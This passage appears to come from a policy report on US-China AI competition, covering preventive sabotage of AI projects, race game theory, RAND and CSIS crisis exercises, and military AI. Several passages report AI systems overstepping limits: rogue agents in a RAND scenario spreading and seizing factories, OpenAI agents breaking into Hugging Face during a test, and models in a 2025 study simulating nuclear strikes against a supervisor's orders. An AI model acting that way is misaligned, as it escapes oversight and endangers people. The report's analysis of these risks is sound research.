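**Dispersed or hidden projects.** Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack could also put its computers underground or divide a training run among many sites. Delaney answers that the computing power for AI is still concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that hiding it would take the leader in the race time and money. This answer depends on how visible large data centres remain, and it also gives the follower a reason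 to act before the leader has dispersed its projects.

**Rapid recovery.** Losing a data centre need not end a project if the state has others. The model used earlier for chip controls, in which the effective compute behind the best AI models grows about twelvefold a year, gives a rough estimate of the delay. If an attack destroyed half of the leader's computing power and growth then continued at the same rate, the leader would recover its loss in a little over three months. To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's definition, an attack would have to destroy about 71 per cent of the leader's computing power.

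The real delay could be longer if chip factories are already fully booked, since the country couldn't quickly replace its chips, or shorter if it takes over computers doing other work. An attacker that is only a few months behind may not need a long delay, because one successful attack could be enough to catch up, and it could attack again. Delaney adds that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military work, even if every data centre was still running.

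**Uncertain attribution.** Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND reply, observes in Kreps and colleagues that it would be obvious who launched a large missile strike, but might not be obvious who was behind hacking, sabotage or an assassination. This makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Washington could easily blame Beijing for a Russian attack, or for a fault in American software.

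Deniability has the advantage that a victim who wants to avoid war can pretend not to know who was responsible. But a state can't communicate a red line through secret sabotage. If American engineers blamed a bug for a ruined training run, they would fix it and carry on. China would have to make the attack recognisable for Delaney's gradual signalling to work, and would then lose much of the protection of secrecy.

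**Nuclear retaliation.** China would have to expect a fierce response to any physical attack on American soil. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that AI facilities are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack might look more aggressive than intended. James Fearon argues that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence, which would be another problem for MAIM. If China's missiles would still protect it from an America with superintelligence, China has much less to fear and so less reason to attack.

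The usual reply is that states can limit themselves to less escalatory sabotage, since cyberattacks between rivals are already common. Delaney also thinks that ideas about acceptable attacks can change quickly, as MAD would have seemed absurd in the 1930s. There is some recent evidence for this, as Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, while it was fighting the United States. The attacks show that data centres have become military targets, but neither of those countries has nuclear weapons, so it remains unclear whether anyone would bomb a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. A war over Taiwan would make that more plausible, because China and the United States might already be striking each other's territory.

 

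Hacking that ruins a training run would probably not start a nuclear war, and a government might expect to get away with it. But a large AI project can recover more easily from hacking than from other kinds of attack. A state may therefore find it hard to credibly threaten sabotage strong enough to stop a determined rival.

### The race as a game

Game theory can also help show what a threat of sabotage might change. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability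 x, less than one half, of developing AGI first.

The table uses invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B, 10 for c and 20 per cent for x. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps to the baseline | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| United States accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of receiving 100 or 20, for an average of 60. If only the United States accelerates, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and its average to 84, but the danger subtracts 10, leaving 74. If China accelerates, the United States still does better by accelerating too, because it gets 50 instead of 26. China faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50, although both would have preferred 60.

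The result changes if the danger is greater. Accelerating against a cautious rival is better than staying cautious only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is 24 here, so if c rises from 10 to 30, the United States gets 54 by accelerating alone and 60 by staying cautious. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Mutual caution is now stable, but mutual racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating.

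MAIM could have a similar effect. In the table, accelerating alone brings a gain of 14, so a threat of sabotage with an expected loss of more than 14 would remove the incentive to do so. But the threat has to be believable, and sabotage may be tempting even when nobody is racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, the simplest game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

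Root finds that the pressure to compete increases when countries choose repeatedly, but Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can encourage caution, because a country that accelerates today may lose the benefits of cooperation for years. In their model, this effect depends on how soon AGI might arrive. With the values in the table, and if countries can't change their strategies later, cooperation requires mutual caution to yield about 1.6 units more per round than accelerating alone when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. At 50 per cent, the required difference is 14 units. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when a preventive attack would be most tempting.

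Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing greatly increases several dangers even for the winner, including preventive war, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Racing also makes the other side more likely to race, whereas in a one-round game each player treats the other's choice as fixed. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. That would leave room for a limited form of MAIM, used to support an agreement instead of replacing one.

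### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack on AGI projects into three groups, each of which changes one term in the condition above. A state can protect its projects so that an attack is less likely to work (a lower s), threaten to retaliate (a higher C), or reassure its rival and share some of the benefits (a lower L).

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, relies mainly on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. This preparation is the centre of his plan, and includes dispersing and defending data centres, keeping spare capacity and practising recovery.

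He is less worried than Hendrycks and colleagues because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If so, there would be no single moment when one side gained complete dominance or an attack was justified. He supports this with reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Amodei's claim in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development is some evidence against a gradual path, although faster research would not by itself immediately produce military power.

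Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to "ride out" an attack on its AI industry and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They are not trying to win the race or slow it down. This makes their strategy easier for Washington to adopt than an agreement with Beijing, but it does little to reduce the danger that an American or Chinese AI escapes control.

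In the earlier example, resilience that cut a missile strike's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent would reduce its expected benefit for the frightened leader from 30 to 15. The leader would lose 20 by striking, so the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Reassurance could also be enough to deter it. If the leader came to believe that the harm from losing the race would be 60 instead of 100, the strike's expected benefit would fall from 30 to 18.

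But Fearon's commitment problem makes reassurance difficult. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. He mentions the idea of building American AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to create systems without that rule. China would need a way to verify this, and the United States might not want to limit its own options.

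Compliance with any agreement about AI is difficult to check. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. This could make military use of AI easier to monitor, but a secret attempt to build superintelligence might happen in a civilian laboratory.

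MAIM and resilience also require opposite kinds of data centre. Under MAIM, a government would want them far from cities and vulnerable enough to sabotage that a rival could feel safe, whereas under Mazarr's plan or AGI Rideout it would want them dispersed and hard to damage. A country that moved from one to the other would go through a dangerous period, because the frightened leader would have a reason to attack immediately if a strike worth 30 today were known to be worth only 15 next year.

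## Crisis exercises about a rival's AI breakthrough

Whether a government would attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI, and no military crisis has yet tested those beliefs. Researchers therefore use crisis exercises, in which people play officials, are told of a breakthrough and decide what to do.

RAND runs a series of crisis exercises called Day After AGI. Each session lasts two hours and usually has ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the national security sessions, they mostly play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. The players discuss one set of events, then receive and discuss further news, which is usually worse. By autumn 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team, RAND had run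 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### News of a Chinese breakthrough

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times, which would mean 60 to 96 players in total if each game was the usual size. American intelligence first tells the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

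The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI. Many of their proposals were mild, such as more investment, looser energy regulation and letting AI companies use government data, some of it classified. But Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind than about AI endangering humanity wanted to obstruct China's programme or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety would have given up part of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage also wanted to move so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

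This fits the idea that two leaders can look at the same data centre and disagree about bombing it only because they hold different beliefs. However, the players already held their beliefs before the exercise, and those who expect a lasting advantage may also be more hawkish in general. If so, changing their view of AI would not change their advice much. A better test would give half the groups a briefing that predicts a lasting advantage and the other half one that predicts a short advantage, then compare their recommendations.

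RAND has since designed a game, Breakwater, to study preventive attack directly. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026), the game is meant to examine when competitors would use hacking, military force or other hostile measures to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater doesn't yet show how much beliefs about timing matter.

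In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, China has already made its breakthrough. American intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. As it comes into use, American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecoms companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The attacks could also have come from an AI system that has escaped its operators, or from a third party exploiting the confusion.

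RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report and describes the players as strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. The players also felt they knew too little about LING MAO's capabilities or the progress of comparable American models. "Many" could mean most of the players in every session or a few in each, so the post is better evidence that sabotage seemed reasonable to some players than of how many favoured it.

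Several players described the situation as "use it or lose it". This pressure can make people act before they know enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that LING MAO will give China a decisive advantage, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. Sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of preventing that advantage, and retaliation would do 10 units of harm.

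- Sabotage now is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 10.
- If Washington waits a week and finds out whether the danger is real, it can attack only if it needs to. That is worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) = 15, so waiting is better.
- If LING MAO's repairs cut the chance of successful sabotage to 15 per cent during that week, waiting is worth only 2.5, and attacking on a guess becomes the better choice.

With these numbers, Washington should wait only if its chance of success will still be above 30 per cent a week later. The pressure to attack comes from China fixing its own software. This is a security dilemma, because an almost purely defensive measure makes an American attack more likely.

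Real events in 2026 reversed the roles in these exercises. The new hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, was American, so Beijing had to decide how worried to be.

### Attacks by an unknown culprit

The players in Cyber Surprise are unsure who attacked them, and this uncertainty is the central problem in another RAND scenario. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four sessions with 50 players, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and started to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

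Before receiving that news, all four groups discussed who was to blame, and their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The first two columns of this table summarise Smith and colleagues' findings, and the third is an inference from them.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Danger if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | A crisis with a country whose help is badly needed |
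| Terrorists | Form a broad coalition, preferably including China | A guilty China gains time and learns what investigators know |
| Rogue AI agents | Work quickly with China to lock down networks | The United States reveals its weak points to the attacker |

The players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures. So a government in this position might act against China before it had good evidence, partly because it feared another attack.

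The groups also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Once they knew about the agents, they looked for ways to fight back, from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also worried that China or another country might exploit the chaos. Even so, all four groups considered international cooperation vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

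Attribution was no easier when China really was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. This adds to doubts about whether a country could communicate a red line through sabotage.

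Even players who know who is responsible may disagree about the threshold for escalation. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus is accidentally released while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on the thresholds for escalation and deterrence.

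### Letting the rival respond

In the Principals Committee sessions, every player advises the American president and no one plays China, so a group can recommend sabotaging LING MAO without finding out how China would respond. RAND also writes the second turn in advance, so the players can't see whether restraint would calm the crisis or aggression would worsen it. Of the five links in an escalation pathway, RAND's script supplies two, the new capability and the news of it. The players supply two more when they decide how threatening the capability is and what to do about it. The session ends before the fifth, the rival's response.

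Games with several teams can include a rival's response. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This resembles the attack that MAIM predicts from a state that is behind. But the article does not report how often this happens, and a team losing a game has less to fear from a war than a government does.

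The moderator of an exercise can also produce the escalation. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring enormous power, and within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, which shows how quickly belief in a race can lead to economic denial. The moderator supplied the higher odds of invasion, so they are evidence only of what the moderator or the game's designers believed.

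On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. The think tank had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names four representatives and Puerto Rico's resident commissioner among the participants, who also included congressional staff. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began, so the account of the moves comes from CSIS.

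In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China holds a huge military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan. Its hackers prepare to attack the transport networks that American forces would need. Each side divides a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five are traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involve newer weaknesses, such as AI logistics software and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side wins a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side.

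The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT services that connect shipping companies to the military. In the third move, it targeted the data that AI systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation while leaving Washington unsure what was happening.

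That is plausible, but the rules of the game may explain much of the result. Suppose the defenders have 30 tokens and put three on each target. An attacker who can see this needs only six tokens to win one target. Real hackers often have the same advantage, so the rule isn't unreasonable. In CSIS's account, Red Kraken responded to the American moves by shifting towards whatever the Americans had left exposed. But any competent attacker would have done the same, so the moves are weak evidence about Beijing in particular.

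CSIS also believes the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but that would require comparing the agent's choices with those of Chinese officials. The documented operations it learned from are only those that investigators detected and traced to China, and none took place during a war with the United States.

The National Security Institute at George Mason University also used an AI adversary, in a war game about a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. The AI, like the human players, received deliberately incomplete information (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). This is useful for studying escalation because an adversary with complete information can't misread a defensive move as an attack.

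Red Kraken was mainly about delay, and its scenario did not include a sudden leap in Chinese AI. The lawmakers had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, but the tokens measured control of targets, not the risk of war. CSIS recommends varying that risk in future exercises. Representative Michael McCaul, a participant, said that China's capabilities were three to five months behind, which he called "not very long, in my judgment". His figure is towards the short end of the published estimates for cyber skills.

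### What the results can support

Exercises are good at revealing options, disagreements and missing information. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". If even one group notices that the US government has no reliable way to check a company's claim to have AGI, the problem is worth fixing, whatever the other groups said. The repeated requests for faster attribution and a back channel to Beijing are useful for the same reason.

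These exercises are much weaker evidence about how likely a real government is to attack. Suppose all six Cyber Surprise groups had recommended sabotage. Even if they were a random sample of similar groups, an analyst could be 95 per cent confident only that more than 61 per cent of such groups would recommend it. If none of the four Robot Insurgency groups had recommended attacking China, the true share of similar groups that would recommend an attack could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the same level of confidence.

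The players weren't a random sample, either. RAND looked for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so they may take AI more seriously than the average cabinet member. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One session had a single official among 12 players, while another had 11 officials and no analysts. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between sessions. With only four groups, it would be hard to tell whether differences in advice came from the players' backgrounds, the scenario changes or chance.

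Even with a perfect sample, the exercises would show only how people respond once the crisis has happened, not how likely it is to happen. Suppose 60 per cent of governments would choose sabotage in a crisis like Cyber Surprise. If such a crisis has a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years, the chance of sabotage by this route is 3 per cent, but if it has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of sabotage is 30 per cent.

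The premises also remove some of the doubt that real officials would face. In Two Moonshots, the intelligence report says the Party has decided to race to AGI, a question on which China specialists disagree. The $200 billion it plans to spend in a year is more than China's entire new state venture fund. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn for certain within a week that rogue AI caused the attack, whereas a real investigation might take months or reach no conclusion. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible harm was so large. That premise seems less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, though they did far less damage than the agents in the scenario.

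Players in RAND's sessions also discuss options that their fictional staff present to them. If a group talks about sabotage, the idea may have come from the person who wrote the briefing. Reports would be easier to interpret if they separated options players invented from those they were given.

Players in an exercise might be bolder than real officials, because a reckless recommendation won't kill anyone or lose them an election. But they also don't experience the anger, exhaustion and public pressure that could follow 26 deaths in Los Angeles. Players in two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions discussed how the public might react, but they didn't have to face that reaction. The bias could go in either direction, so readers can't correct for it by assuming that real governments would be more cautious.

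### What Chinese players would add

Some exercises have involved officials from other countries. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit a government-backed model called FlowGPT, and then an equally capable open-weight competitor appears with few safeguards. Governments have some leverage over the first model but not the second. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. These exercises can't show how Beijing would react to an American attack.

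Public accounts don't make clear whether anyone has held an exercise on an AI breakthrough with Chinese players. Smith and colleagues don't identify any of their 50 players as Chinese, and in Red Kraken, software played Beijing. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that its 26 games had players from the United States, Europe and Asia, which may or may not include China. Those games were about the economy, but the players faced a dilemma over China. Adopting AI faster to keep pace could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could reduce US economic and political influence.

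If an American group decided to sabotage LING MAO, Chinese players could say whether they would blame Washington, whether they would see the attack as a limited warning or the start of a war, and how they would respond. Americans playing the Chinese side can only guess, and they may make the same wrong assumptions about Beijing as the Americans playing Washington.

Organisers could do this by running mirror-image sessions in the two countries. A group in Washington would play Two Moonshots, while a group in Beijing responded to news that the US government had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Beijing session would arguably have the more realistic premise, since a US congressional commission recommended such a project in 2024. The organisers could then show each group what the other had decided. If both groups called their own measures defensive and the other's aggressive, that would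 be direct evidence of a security dilemma, at least among the participants.

Such an exercise would have its own biases. Serving officials on both sides would have reasons to hide or exaggerate what would make them attack, as Fearon's theory of bargaining predicts. Retired officials and academics could speak more freely but might know less about what their leaders think. Players might also want to seem reasonable in front of foreigners, which would make the exercise more peaceful than a real crisis.

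Robot Insurgency would probably be the easiest scenario to start with, because rogue AI would threaten both countries and neither side would have to discuss attacking the other in the second turn. The four American groups wanted to get used to discussing this danger with China before they needed its help, and playing the scenario together would be one way to begin.

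## AI advice and autonomous weapons in a military crisis

In most of these crisis exercises, people made the decisions after reading a briefing. In a real crisis, software might already have picked targets, drafted the options and positioned the nearest drones. The software could leave leaders less time to think, give them bad advice, or start the shooting by mistake.

### What the two armed forces use

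American forces already use AI in war. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help find targets. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox journalist Keating (2026) reports that the United States has used Maven to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine. Keating also cites US officials who say that American forces widely used both Maven and Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran. A targeting mistake there killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, but it isn't clear whether either system contributed to it.

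The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, plans to go much further. In a January 2026 memo, it ordered seven AI projects (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network will develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.) Swarm Forge will test new ways of fighting with AI, and GenAI.mil is meant to give commercial models to three million staff. The Pentagon required first demonstrations within six months, but a demonstration is far from a system that units rely on. The United States is also developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to help stop an invasion of Taiwan.

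The memo's approach to risk may matter more than any single project. Under the memo, commanders must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", where "imperfect alignment" means that AI doesn't quite do what its users intend. The memo also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

China's doctrine is at least as ambitious. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China believes the next military revolution will come with "intelligentized" warfare. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, this means fully integrating AI, big data and advanced computing into the joint force. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, places AI within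 Xi Jinping's plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. Much of the doctrine therefore describes future goals.

There is less public evidence of what Chinese units use now. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which found AI in Chinese warship management systems, language models that evaluate threats, and autonomous vehicles for surveillance and strikes. This could mean anything from a trial on one ship to fleet-wide use. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) says China has been catching up in generative AI. But the Pentagon's report covers events only to the start of 2025 (The Tribune, *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*), so it omits the stronger Chinese models released since.

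### Less time to decide

If one side uses AI to find and hit targets faster, the other has less time to work out what is happening. It may then hand more of its own response to software, which puts the first side under the same pressure. Each step makes military sense, but together they can leave both governments too little time to stop a fight.

The pressure is greatest when nuclear weapons might be involved. On a Lawfare podcast, Keating said that a president might have 30 minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 12 minutes to check the warning. The president then has 18 minutes to decide. AI that checked the warning in two minutes would leave 28. But if the missile came from a nearby submarine and took only eight minutes, the same AI would leave six.

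Stephen Herzog, a nuclear scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines how software could cause such a change. The United States tries to fire a long-range conventional missile at a Chinese target, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear. American analysts could face the same problem, because some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

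A conventional war that moves too fast could also push the losing side towards nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI let America quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Qi describes a similar "use it or lose it" dilemma for a country that fears AI will help its rival find its nuclear forces.

### Too much trust in machine advice

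A leader can keep the final decision and still depend on AI software. The software sorts the reports, ranks the threats and suggests a few responses, and officers who are short of time or can't see the underlying data pass them on. The leader then chooses only from those responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that such lists may neglect creative options.

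A high accuracy figure can mislead officers who rely on a warning system. Suppose a system classifies 95 per cent of unusual sensor readings correctly, and one reading in 1,000 comes from a real attack. Only about 2 per cent of its attack reports would be right, because harmless readings are so much more common. An officer who knows only that the system is "95 per cent accurate" could easily assume that an attack report is probably right. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, also told Keating that an enemy might feed false data to the system.

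In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team had to recommend rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly described its accuracy as high or low. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices.

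This could mean that the experts gave too little thought to reliability. But they may have distrusted both versions, or the experiment, with 48 teams, may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Outside the laboratory, the top American general in South Korea has said that he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions, though this doesn't show that he follows its advice uncritically.

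### A weapon that fires by mistake

In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a war game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which American congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese generals. In the scenario, set in May 2026, Washington announces new missiles for Taiwan, and both countries hold military exercises nearby. A Chinese maritime militia then fires on an American helicopter without hurting anyone.

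A Chinese naval commander asks permission to switch on an AI system that coordinates the defences of every ship in the region. It can tell friend from foe and respond faster than a person. It was 95 per cent accurate in tests but has never been used in combat. Keating's group allowed its use in "human-in-the-loop" mode, which requires a final human order before it fires.

A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several soldiers. American politicians called for retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and intelligence suggested that Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. The players had not ordered the system to fire, but the Americans had good reason to see it as an attack.

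The organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game can't show how likely one is. It does show that choosing a setting doesn't guarantee control of a weapon. Requiring human approval protects against a wrong recommendation but not against a fault that makes the system fire without that approval. Every group kept the human-in-the-loop setting however dangerous the crisis became, so even a cautious government could face this kind of accident.

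Even a small error rate can make a mistake likely in a crowded sea. If a system misjudges 5 per cent of ambiguous contacts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 contacts is 64 per cent. If a person checked each judgement and caught nine mistakes in ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The lower figure assumes that the person has time to check and that the system does not act until they respond.

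A government might want a weapon that fires automatically because it would make the government's threats more believable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has imagined Kennedy programming American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the 1962 blockade of Cuba. Moscow might have taken that more seriously than a threat Kennedy could back down from. But no captain could have held fire on a ship he judged to be lost or harmless.

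### Language models in war games

Researchers have also asked language models to advise governments or act as them in simulations. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), had each of five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, with escalation scores from −2 for peace negotiations or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Rivera and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from scholarship that covers escalation more than de-escalation, but they didn't test this.

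Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by having three versions of ChatGPT play the same Taiwan game as the human teams. GPT-3.5 statistically matched how often the experts chose 16 of 21 actions, but the more capable GPT-4o matched on only nine. The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, though two of them were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for particular leaders.

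These models are now out of date, but the concern remains with newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In that study, better reasoning did not make the models safer, and some simulated nuclear strikes went against a supervisor's orders.

Simple changes to a model's instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small French model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation barely helped. They conclude that calls to restrict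 these models in national security are premature.

That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small model in one scenario. The experiment also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims, which matters because a country can avoid escalation by giving in to every demand. If 50 words can make a model calmer, other wording of the same length might also make it more aggressive.

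### Are Chinese models more aggressive?

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a study by the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, asked models to advise named countries. Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time, but two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as aggressive. Some models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. If both sides in a Taiwan crisis used such a model, it might encourage Washington to act and Beijing to wait.

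Shortly before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* cited a follow-up study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen were also the most likely to threaten nuclear use and to recommend that countries acquire nuclear weapons.

A larger study from that August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), does not support this contrast. Its team included that article's two authors. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

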